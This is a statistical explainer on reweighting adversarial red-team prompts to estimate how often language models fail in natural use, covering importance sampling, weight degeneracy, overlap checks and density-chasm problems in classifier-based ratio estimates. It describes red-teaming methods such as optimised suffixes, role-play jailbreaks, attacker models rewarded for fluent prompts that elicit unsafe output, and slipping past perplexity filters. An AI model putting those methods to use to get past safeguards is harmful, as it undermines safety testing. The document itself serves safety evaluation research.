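# Reweighting adversarial prompts to natural use: weight degeneracy and the density-chasm problem

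## What reweighting red-team prompts is meant to estimate

Red teaming a language model means deliberately searching for prompts that make it produce unwanted output, such as weapon-making instructions or an abusive reply. Importance sampling is an older statistical technique for estimating the probability of a rare event. It draws samples from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change in distribution. Reweighting adversarial prompts to natural use applies this technique to the prompts a red team found, and tries to estimate how often the same failure happens when ordinary people use the model.

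Reweighting uses a pool of prompts from the adversarial search and a sample of natural prompts. The natural sample might come from a product's own logs or from a public collection such as WildChat, a set of conversations that users of a free ChatGPT service agreed to release. The goal is to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen natural prompt causes the failure.

The failure rate on hard prompts is a poor guide to the rate in natural use, because no fixed factor converts one into the other. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused misbehaviour before, the model produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time. In production the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, about 1,200 times lower. For sexual content, the production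 rate was only about 60 times lower. For extremism, the hard prompts produced no failures, while production traffic had 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

When failures are common enough, it makes sense to skip the red-team prompts and count failures on natural ones. This stops working when failures are rare. Estimating the probability ε of an event to within 10% relative error takes about 100/ε samples (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*), which is 10¹¹ samples for a one-in-a-billion event. With far fewer, the count is almost always zero, and we cannot use a count of zero to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Williams and colleagues likewise note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour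 and then correcting for the skew. A red-team pool is a skewed sample that already exists, which makes it tempting to correct.

### Two distributions and the ratio between them

The natural distribution $p(x)$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from ordinary use is exactly $x$. The red-team distribution $q(x)$ is the probability that the adversarial search produces $x$. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the red team this way, as a process that generates inputs and has some chance of success even when it usually fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the related point that attack success rates estimate a property of a population only if a threat model specifies a distribution over attacks.

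The natural distribution $p$ is partly a choice, so a failure rate has a definite meaning only when $p$ is stated. Williams and colleagues exclude enterprise and API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached, from their production rates. When they replaced recent production prompts with WildChat, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, go further and construct an artificial prompt distribution that they can calculate with. Their failure probabilities change with the distribution, and they warn against reading them as deployment rates.

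The density ratio, or weight, is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A prompt that the search produces a million times more often than users do has a weight of one millionth. Weights this small are easier to handle as natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.7, and a factor of a million is 13.8 nats.

Three more terms describe how far apart the two distributions lie. The support of a distribution is the set of prompts to which it gives non-zero probability. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over prompts drawn from $p$, in nats. The divergence from $q$ to $p$ instead averages $\ln(q/p)$ over prompts drawn from $q$, and the two can differ greatly. AUC is the probability that a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of prompts scores a random prompt from one set above a random prompt from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the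 classifier cannot separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them fully.

### The identity

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if prompt $x$ causes the failure and 0 if it does not. Averaging $w(x)f(x)$ over the red team's prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[w(x)f(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$
$$= \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}].$$

The $q$ cancels, leaving the natural failure rate. Wu and Hilton use this identity to estimate how often a small transformer outputs a particular token on inputs drawn from a distribution they specified in advance.

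The cancellation requires only that $q(x)$ be above zero wherever $p(x)f(x)$ is. The search must therefore be able to produce every failing prompt that ordinary users might type, but it can ignore harmless prompts because they add nothing to the sum. If the search cannot reach some natural failures, the average converges to only the part of the failure rate that comes from prompts it can reach. This estimate is too low, and the error cannot be detected from the pool alone.

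Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt may produce the behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this with an elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour. The derivation stays the same when this probability replaces the 0 or 1. However, a prompt that produces the behaviour 2% of the time may enter the pool after doing so once, and counting it as a certain failure overstates its contribution fiftyfold. Jones and colleagues avoid reweighting by assuming that their test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which is not true of a red-team pool.

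### Why q is usually unknown

In textbook importance sampling, the statistician picks $q$ and can therefore compute it, but a red team's $q$ results from a search. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common kinds of attack, one that optimises a suffix using the model's gradients and one in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a jailbreak prompt. In both, each new prompt depends on how the target responded to the previous ones. The probability of reaching a given prompt is then a sum over every route the search could have taken to it, which nobody can calculate.

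Even a search designed with the estimate in mind can have a $q$ that is hard to compute. In one of Wu and Hilton's methods, $q$ is proportional to $p$ times an exponential of the model's score for the target token. They could not compute this $q$ explicitly and had to sample from it with a random walk through prompts.

Adaptive search also makes the samples dependent, since it may produce a hundred variants of one jailbreak rather than a hundred independent finds. Dependence does not bias the average as long as each prompt on its own has distribution $q$, but it makes the average much noisier than one from the same number of independent prompts. Worse, a search that builds on its own successes can settle on one kind of failure and never find another. Owen gives an example with two Gaussian variables, where the rare event is that the larger one exceeds 6. Either variable can cause the event,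 but an adaptive method drifts towards cases caused by one of them, misses those caused by the other, and underestimates the probability by about half.

The other half of the ratio, $p$, is no easier to obtain. Wu and Hilton know $p$ because they built it token by token, but for real users we have only a log of what they typed, with no formula for its probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, count the need for exact input probabilities among the drawbacks of importance sampling over prompts. In practice, $w$ therefore has to be estimated by comparing two sets of samples, usually with a classifier.

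### The failure-only pool

Red teams often discard attempts that did not make the model fail. The most common shortcut in importance sampling doesn't work on the remaining pool, which contains only failures.

The shortcut is self-normalising. If the weights are known only up to an unknown constant, divide by their sum:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)f(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

The constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But in a pool containing only failures, $f(x_i)=1$ for every prompt, so the numerator equals the denominator and the estimate is 100% whatever the weights, even if the model is nearly perfect. Replacing $f$ with freshly measured elicitation probabilities may bring the estimate below 100%, but it is still an average over prompts selected because they produced failures.

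Owen's support conditions explain what went wrong. For the plain average, $q$ must cover the natural failures. For the self-normalised average, $q$ must cover everything natural users type, including harmless prompts, because the denominator estimates the total mass of $p$. When the event is rare, the best sampling distribution for a self-normalised estimate puts half its draws outside the event, whereas a failure-only pool has none there.

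Estimating a failure rate from a pool that contains only failures requires absolute weights, with the correct normalizing constant. The estimate is the average weight, so if every weight is three times too large, the estimate is too.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a team made 5,000 attempts and kept the 100 that worked. If $q$ describes all the attempts, the sum of the 100 weights has to be divided by 5,000, because the 4,900 failed attempts count as zeros in the average. Dividing by 100 gives a rate fifty times too high. But if the weights come from comparing the 100 kept prompts with natural ones, $q$ already describes the kept prompts, and 100 is the correct divisor. The two conventions are easy to confuse, and the wrong result can look plausible.

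### A worked example

A failure-only pool might contain three kinds of prompt: gibberish strings from an optimiser, elaborate role-play, and an ordinary question with an unlucky wording. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that real users are unlikely to produce the gibberish strings. This example treats each kind as a single prompt and assumes that no other prompt fails.

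| Kind | q | p | w = p/q | Share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000011 | 0.9% |
| Role-play | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 9% |
| Ordinary question | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 90% |

The true failure rate is the sum of the $p$ column, 0.000111, or 111 failures per million natural prompts. The identity gives the same number: 0.90 × 0.0000011 + 0.09 × 0.00011 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000111. Ninety per cent of the failure rate comes from a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the pool.

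The distributions are very far apart. The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ is 13.2 nats. It is infinite from $p$ to $q$ because natural use consists almost entirely of harmless prompts and the pool contains none. An ideal classifier would separate the two distributions with an AUC above 0.9998. The support condition for the plain average still holds, so the method gives the right answer with enough draws.

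With 100 draws from $q$ and every weight known exactly, the chance that the ordinary question never turns up is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The estimate is then around 0.000011, ten times too low. There is also a 37% chance that the question turns up exactly once, which makes the estimate about right, and a 26% chance that it turns up at least twice, which makes the estimate roughly double the truth or more. The identity guarantees only that these errors cancel when averaged over many repetitions, but a red team has just one pool of draws.

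The low estimate also has a misleadingly small standard error. When the ordinary question is missing, the analyst would use the remaining weights to report about 11 failures per million with a standard error of about 3 per million, although the true value is about thirty standard errors away.

### Two ways to fail

The example failed even though every weight was exact, because the weights were too uneven for 100 draws. In this condition, called weight degeneracy, a few samples have nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on them. Owen shows how easily this happens in a simulation that estimates how often a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. He multiplied all the task times by four to make overruns common and drew 10,000 samples. One sample had 43% of the weight, and the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would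 give the same precision, was 4.9.

The problem is worse for text because a prompt's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe the effect for model outputs, where modest discrepancies at each token accumulate into highly variable weights. The same arithmetic applies to prompts. A ratio of 1.05 per token, multiplied over 200 tokens, gives a weight of about 17,000.

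The other problem is that the weights may be impossible to estimate. If we have only samples from $p$ and $q$, we have to infer the ratio from them, and when the two sets barely overlap they contain almost no information about it. A density chasm is a gap so wide that a classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly but estimates their ratio badly. In the worked example, where the weights were known, taking 1,000 draws from $q$ would have reduced the chance of missing the ordinary question to below one in 20,000, but more draws don't correct an estimate whose weights are wrong.

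In practice the two problems compound each other. If the estimated weight of the optimised strings is ten times too high, an error of 2.3 nats, the estimated failure rate rises by 8%. The same error in the weight of the ordinary question raises it ninefold, from 0.000111 to 0.00101. But a pool of 100 prompts contains about ninety optimised strings and, on average, one ordinary question, so there is far less data for estimating the weight that affects the result more.

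## Checking how far red-team prompts and natural prompts overlap

Before estimating any weights, it is worth checking whether the red-team and natural prompts overlap at all. The usual check is to train a classifier to guess which set a prompt came from, then measure its accuracy on prompts it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, the two sets may be similar enough to reweight. If it is almost always right, few red-team prompts resemble what users type, and the weights will probably be very uneven, very hard to estimate, or both.

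Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. The 2023 review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* traces the idea to Friedman in 2004. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) turned it into a procedure. They label the two samples 0 and 1, shuffle them, split them into training and test sets, train a classifier, and compare its test accuracy with chance.

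### Running the check

For red-team prompts, the random shuffle has to go. An adapted version looks like this:

1. Collect similar numbers of natural and red-team prompts, and delete near-duplicates.
2. Group the red-team prompts by search run and the natural prompts by source. Put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If all the natural prompts come from one product's log, group them by user.
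3. Train a classifier. Logistic regression on general-purpose text embeddings is a cheap start, and a fine-tuned language model is stronger. Embeddings from a safety classifier are a bad choice, since they can make the estimated ratio collapse.
4. Compute the AUC on the test set.
5. Repeat with other groups in the test set, and report the range.

If the split doesn't group variants of the same jailbreak, a random shuffle puts some in training and others in the test set, so the classifier can score well just by recognising that jailbreak.

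Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar problem on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, using linear classifiers that separate malicious prompts from benign ones by a language model's internal activations. The AUC was 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. Across four language models the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any clue to a prompt's dataset also revealed its label. The same is true of a red-team pool and a natural log. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed the two classes, so the problem isn't limited to single-class datasets.

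AUC is more convenient than accuracy because it doesn't depend on a cut-off or on the relative sizes of the two sets. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also uses AUC as the test statistic. The p-value from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's procedure is less useful here because nobody expects the two distributions to be identical, and we want to know how far apart they are.

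Accuracy does have one advantage, which is that it translates directly into overlap. According to *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), the best possible accuracy on a balanced test set is

$$a^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\right],$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of prompts. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.98, which leaves at most 2% of probability in common. The same paper bounds the sampling error. With 1,000 independent test prompts, the measured accuracy is within about 4.3 points of the classifier's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Ten search runs that each produced 100 near-copies are much closer to ten independent prompts than to 1,000, so the real uncertainty is far larger.

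A low AUC is weaker evidence that the two sets overlap than a high AUC is that they differ. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) shows the test wrongly returning 0.5 for distributions that differ, because of too few samples or a poor choice of neural network. If a simple classifier gives 0.6, a stronger one may still separate the sets, so it makes sense to try one before concluding that they overlap.

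A high AUC isn't conclusive either, particularly when the pool contains only failures. As in the worked example, a good classifier will separate mostly harmless natural prompts from a pool of failures even when the pool covers every natural failure. The overlap that matters is between the pool and the natural prompts that cause failures. If the log contains a few known failures, scoring them with the classifier helps check this. If they score like ordinary natural prompts, the search probably missed, or rarely produced, the kind of failure that users run into.

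### Why text separates so easily

Red-team prompts differ from natural ones in many ways at once. They concentrate on forbidden topics, and they are often longer because a role-play scenario takes more words than a question. Many share a template, and prompts written by an attacker model repeat the phrases and punctuation that model uses most.

Some red-team prompts also contain token strings that almost nobody would type. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and its natural logarithm is the average number of nats per token. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well perplexity separates twelve families of jailbreak prompts from real users' prompts. For one family that contains improbable strings, the AUC was 1.000 on three of four language models. Averaged over all twelve families, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Removing gibberish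 from a pool therefore won't be enough to make it match natural prompts, because most of these families are fluent and differ from natural prompts in other ways.

The small per-token differences in probability that make weights uneven also make red-team prompts easy to distinguish from natural ones. If red-team prompts are on average 0.2 nats per token more probable under the search than under natural use, the gap over 100 tokens is 20 nats, a probability ratio of about 485 million.

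The effect on AUC is easy to calculate if the tokens contribute independently and the total log ratio is roughly normal. Call the KL divergence $D$. Then $\ln(q/p)$ has mean $D$ for red-team prompts and $-D$ for natural ones. Its variance is $2D$ in both cases, because the weights must average to 1 under $q$. The difference between one random red-team prompt and one random natural prompt has mean $2D$ and standard deviation $2\sqrt{D}$, so

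$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(\sqrt{D}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.2 nats per token, the best possible AUC is 0.67 after one token, 0.84 after five, 0.987 after 25 and 0.999996 after 100. Real tokens aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* describes the same effect for data in general, with small differences in every dimension producing a test accuracy that is correct but surprisingly high.

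The calculation also shows where AUC stops being informative. With 1,000 prompts on each side, there are a million pairs to compare. At 20 nats, we would expect about four of them to be in the wrong order, and at 40 nats almost certainly none. The AUC rounds to 1.000 in both cases, but the typical weights differ by a factor of 485 million. The difference between an AUC of 0.9 and 0.99 is still useful, and those values put an upper bound on the effective sample size we can hope for. An AUC of 1.000 only tells us that the gap is large.

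### Which differences can be removed

Some of the differences come only from how people stored the data. The pool may contain a system prompt along with the user's text while the log contains only the text, or one set may have lost its line breaks. These differences raise the AUC and distort the weights but have nothing to do with failures. The remedy is to process both sets the same way.

Other differences are the reason the prompt works. If we delete the role-play scenario from a role-play jailbreak, the remaining text may look much more natural, but it is a different prompt, and the model may refuse it. We can't remove this kind of difference and still claim to measure the original failure.

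A reasonable way to test whether a feature is incidental is to change it and run the target model again. If the failure probability doesn't change for either red-team or natural prompts, the feature is incidental. The identity then still holds for the cleaned prompts, as long as $p$ and $q$ both describe cleaned text. If the failures disappear, the feature has to stay in the prompts.

One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-2, they found that small formatting artefacts in the malicious half of the bank affected how well the detector ranked one jailbreak family. Over 50 random draws of the bank, the AUC for that family rose with the number of artefacts drawn (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the artefacts with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUC.

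Fomin tried removing such differences from the classifier's features instead of from the text, with little success. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset, performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas deleting random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the same directions seem to carry information about both a prompt's origin and its harmfulness, so deleting them makes harmful prompts harder to detect. None of the seven standard corrections that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

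### What jailbreak detectors show about overlap

Research on jailbreak detection suggests that the measured overlap depends on which natural prompts are used. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to benign prompts from real users. On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. They set the threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. By these detectors' measures, real users' prompts resemble jailbreaks more than curated instructions do, so using curated instructions in place of natural prompts is likely to make the overlap look smaller than it is.

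The same experiments show that the two sets of prompts can overlap even when the AUC is high. For one jailbreak family on Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942. A threshold that flagged 5.4% of ToxicChat prompts caught 11.4% of the family, and one that flagged 7.6% caught all of it. Nearly nine tenths of the family therefore scored in the same narrow band as 11 of the 500 natural prompts (about 2%), and reweighting would depend on those 11.

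Even this overlap is doubtful, because the perplexity filter separated the same family from natural prompts with an AUC of 1.000 on the same model. The density ratio depends on all the features together, and two sets that overlap in one feature can be completely separate in another. The overlap under a single detector's score is therefore an upper limit on the overlap across all features.

Separability can also change sharply when the benign prompts resemble harmful ones. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) scored prompts by how steadily a model's uncertainty about the next token rises or falls as it reads. They compared three sets of harmful requests with two ordinary benign sets and found mean AUCs of 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. When they switched to JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which deliberately resemble harmful requests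 in style, the means fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC to overlap between the two classes, but that can't be the whole explanation. Full overlap would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking has reversed. In the most extreme case, Llama on the StrongREJECT requests, the AUC was 0.090, so flipping the score would separate the sets with an AUC of 0.91. The experiment shows that this score depends heavily on the benign set, but it is poor evidence that the prompts are hard to separate. Nikolenko and colleagues also leave comparisons with simple baselines such as length and topic to future work, so differences in length or topic may account for part of the original 0.941.

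Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained linear classifiers on the internal states of three diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. With the classifier that reads only the prompt, the models refused on average about 1% or less of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. LLaDA refused 12.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, both with and without this classifier, so we can't take those refusals as evidence of overlap.

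All four studies classify harmful prompts against benign ones, whereas reweighting requires distinguishing prompts found by a search from prompts sent by users. Some users make harmful requests or paste in jailbreaks they found online. Those prompts belong to $p$ and are among the most likely to resemble the pool, so leaving them out of the comparison set makes the gap look wider. But a classifier trained to detect prompts found by a search can also use the attacker model's style and the templates, which a harmfulness detector is supposed to ignore, and this makes the sets easier to separate. I expect the second effect to be larger for automated searches, but the detector studies don't show whether it is, so finding out for a given pool requires running the check on it.

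### Searching for more probable prompts

Another option is to start with a pool of red-team prompts that overlaps more with natural prompts. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker model using a reward with one term for unsafe output and another for the probability the tested model assigns to the attacker's text. The attacker continued ordinary Reddit conversations, and a safety classifier judged what Llama-3.1 8B wrote next.

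| Source of the prompts | Log perplexity (nats per token) | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 3.067 | 2.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on a set of toxicity prompts | 3.527 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 3.667 | 39.0% |
| Adversarial dialogues written by people | 4.275 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 4.415 | 5.7% |

ASTPrompter found about seven times as many failures as AdvPrompter, using much more probable text. These results come from a single training run, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

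When Hardy and colleagues varied the weight on the probability term, they found a trade-off between the failure rate and how probable the prompts were. The trade-off arises because an attacker that optimises only for failures drifts towards improbable text. Oddly, within each method, the more probable prompts caused failures more often.

This tradeoff may be worthwhile for reweighting, because the failures that such a search misses are mostly improbable and would have had tiny weights anyway, like the optimised strings in the worked example.

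ASTPrompter still leaves a large gap. Its text is 0.6 nats per token less probable than the untuned model's, or 12 nats over 20 tokens. If the untuned model were the natural distribution, the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ would exceed 12 nats whenever the attacker's text is less varied than the model's, because perplexity doesn't measure how concentrated $q$ is.

The untuned model also doesn't match the natural distribution, so the probability term rewards text that a language model would write rather than text that people would write. The human-written dialogues in the table have a log perplexity 1.2 nats per token above the untuned model's, though they are adversarial and so aren't a sample of ordinary use. A search could therefore find prompts with very low perplexity that are still easy to separate from user traffic. Scoring probability with a model fine-tuned on a log of natural prompts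 would give a closer estimate of the natural probability that reweighting requires.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) also requires natural-looking prompts, but for a different reason: simple filters can catch high-perplexity ones. Getting past a filter is much easier than matching the distribution of real use, so the classifier check is still needed when a red-teaming paper calls its prompts "natural".

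### How much natural prompts shift

Natural prompts also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, a similarity score based on text embeddings that runs from 0 (least similar) to 1 (most similar). Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from earlier months scored 0.54 on average against prompts from a later month, and similarity fell further as the time between them grew.

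Differences between groups of users were about as large, averaging 0.61 between groups that differed in when they started using the service or how heavily they used it. The average between places such as California, Paris and Tokyo was 0.05. Some of that regional difference may just be language, because one of the Paris examples is in French even though Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English.

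They also read a small sample of the prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and include explicit formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused the same template. Length and templates also help distinguish red-team prompts from natural ones, so the AUC of the overlap check can change with the month of the log even if the pool stays the same.

It therefore helps to run the classifier on natural prompts alone, for example to compare last year's log with this month's. If it separates those with an AUC of 0.8, the old log is a poor substitute for current use, and adding red-team prompts will not fix that. In the worked example, if the ordinary question became twice as common after the log was collected, the true failure rate would rise from 111 to 211 per million, while an estimate based on the old log would stay at 111.

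## Estimating the ratio with a classifier, and why it fails across a large gap

The classifier from the overlap check can also supply the weights, but they depend on the values of its scores, which are much harder to get right than their order. The AUC depends only on the order, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

### From odds to weights

Suppose the training data contain $n_p$ natural prompts and $n_q$ red-team prompts. We expect a given prompt $x$ to turn up among them in the proportion $n_p\,p(x)$ to $n_q\,q(x)$, so the ideal classifier's probability that $x$ is natural is

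$$c(x) = \frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_p\,p(x) + n_q\,q(x)}.$$

The odds are $c/(1-c)$, which equal $(n_p/n_q)\,p(x)/q(x)$. Rearranging gives the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

With 10,000 natural prompts and 500 red-team prompts, a prompt that has a 2% chance of being natural has odds of 0.0204. Multiplying the odds by $n_q/n_p = 0.05$ gives a weight of 0.00102. Omitting this factor makes every weight, and any estimate from a failure-only pool, 20 times too large.

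*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that over-sampling the smaller set before training doesn't change the resulting ratio, as long as the correction uses the proportions the classifier was trained on. Some training software balances the two classes automatically. The correction factor is then 1, and applying $n_q/n_p$ as well would bring the error back.

Logistic regression and most neural classifiers minimise the logistic loss. For two sets of equal size and a model $r(x)$ of the ratio, it is

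$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\ln\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{1}{1+r(x)}\right].$$

Each $x$ contributes $-p\ln r + (p+q)\ln(1+r)$, which is smallest when $r = p/q$. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) note in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that this loss recovers the scale of the ratio as well as its shape, whereas some other classification losses give the ratio only up to an unknown constant. Because that constant is unknown, those losses are no use for a failure-only pool.

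A common sanity check is to test whether the weights average 1 over draws from $q$. A pool that contains only failures can't pass, because its average weight is the failure rate. We could instead average $1/w$ over natural prompts, which should give 1 if natural use covers everything in the pool. But in the worked example, 90% of that average comes from the optimised string, which appears once in a million natural prompts, so a log of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of containing it.

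### Fitting one language model to each set

Another option is to fine-tune one language model on the natural prompts and another on the red-team prompts, then subtract their log-probabilities. The log weight is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln \hat w(x) = \sum_t \left[\ln \hat p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \ln \hat q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right].$$

Errors also add up across tokens. If the difference is wrong by 0.05 nats per token, always in the same direction, a 200-token prompt has an error of 10 nats and its weight is off by a factor of 22,000. Independent errors of the same size mostly cancel, leaving about 0.7 nats, or a factor of two. Starting both models from the same base model should reduce the systematic error, since any error they share disappears in the subtraction.

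Memorisation is one systematic error that the two models don't share. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred red-team prompts will give those prompts too much probability, which makes their weights too low. Each prompt therefore needs a score from a model that wasn't trained on it or its variants.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) say in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that people usually train a classifier because modelling two high-dimensional densities separately is much harder than estimating their ratio directly. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) add in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* that when the denominator is close to zero, a small error in it can produce a large error in the ratio.

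A language model also gives every string some probability, so this method always returns a finite weight, even for prompts unlike any in the log of natural use. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) reports that its method, which also computes ratios from modelled likelihoods, struggles when the two supports don't overlap. It recommends plotting the log ratios of samples from each distribution, since they become extreme when the supports overlap little. The plot takes almost no effort and works just as well for prompts.

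### The density chasm

Classifiers have a different problem, which Rhodes and colleagues named the density chasm. A classifier trained on sets of equal size might give every natural prompt a log ratio of +10 and every red-team prompt −10. It makes no mistakes, and its loss is 0.000045 per prompt. Multiplying all its logits (the log odds it computes) by four leaves accuracy at 100% and the AUC at 1.000, and lowers the loss by 0.000045, to practically zero. But the log ratio of each red-team prompt goes from −10 to −40, which divides the prompt's weight by ten trillion. If the pool contains only failures, the estimated failure rate drops from 45 in a million to 4 in a billion billion.

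The lower loss is no reason to believe the second number, because once a classifier separates the training sets, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss, whatever the true ratio is. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that in logistic regression no finite coefficients minimize the loss, so they grow without limit while their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the coefficients while slowly rotating their direction. The direction determines which prompts look more natural than others, but the weights also depend on the size of the coefficients, which depends on when training stops.

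In the simplest case, once the classifier separates the prompts well, training it ten times as long makes the estimated failure rate ten times lower. Suppose the classifier has one feature, equal to +1 for every natural prompt and −1 for every red-team prompt, and its logit is $s$ times this feature. The loss per prompt is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. Once $s$ is large, gradient descent increases it at a rate proportional to $e^{-s}$, so $s$ grows like the logarithm of the training time. Each red-team prompt has weight $e^{-s}$, so the weight and the estimated failure rate are both inversely proportional to training time.

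Regularisation stops the growth, but then the penalty sets the answer. Adding $\lambda s^2/2$ to the loss in the same example gives:

| Penalty λ | Log ratio of a red-team prompt | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.0001 | −7.2 | 0.072% |
| 0.000001 | −11.4 | 0.0011% |

All three classifiers separate the two sets of prompts perfectly. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doesn't help much. If the held-out prompts are separable too, cross-validation selects the weakest penalty. If one or two held-out prompts fall on the wrong side of the boundary, they stop the logits from growing, but the estimate then depends on those one or two prompts.

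It therefore makes sense to refit the classifier twice before trusting any weights, once with the penalty ten times stronger and once with it ten times weaker. If the estimated failure rate changes by a large factor while the held-out AUC stays at 1.000, the estimate comes from the penalty.

### A failure with one parameter

One might blame the chasm on neural networks or on text. Rhodes and colleagues ruled out both with a toy problem in one dimension. The numerator $p$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of one millionth, and $q$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The true log ratio is

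$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \approx 13.8 - (5\times 10^{11})\,x^2.$$

The model had exactly this form, with the constant fixed at its true value, so only the coefficient of $x^2$ had to be estimated. A grid search found the minimum of the loss. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth, and neither the model's form nor the optimiser could be at fault.

A rough calculation shows why. Nearly all the draws from $p$ lie within 0.000004 of zero, while the closest of 10,000 draws from $q$ is typically about 0.0001 away. No samples fall in between, so any coefficient that makes the estimated log ratio cross zero in that interval separates the two sets. The loss is lowest at a coefficient of about $2\times10^{9}$, which is a few hundred times too small. At $x = 0.00001$, the true log ratio is −36, but this coefficient gives +13.6.

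Adding data reduces the error slowly. With ten times as many samples, the closest draw from $q$ is about ten times closer to zero and the fitted coefficient rises about a hundredfold, so its logarithm improves by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in sample size. Rhodes and colleagues found this pattern up to 100,000 samples, with the error falling linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. They saw the same inefficiency with other common classification losses.

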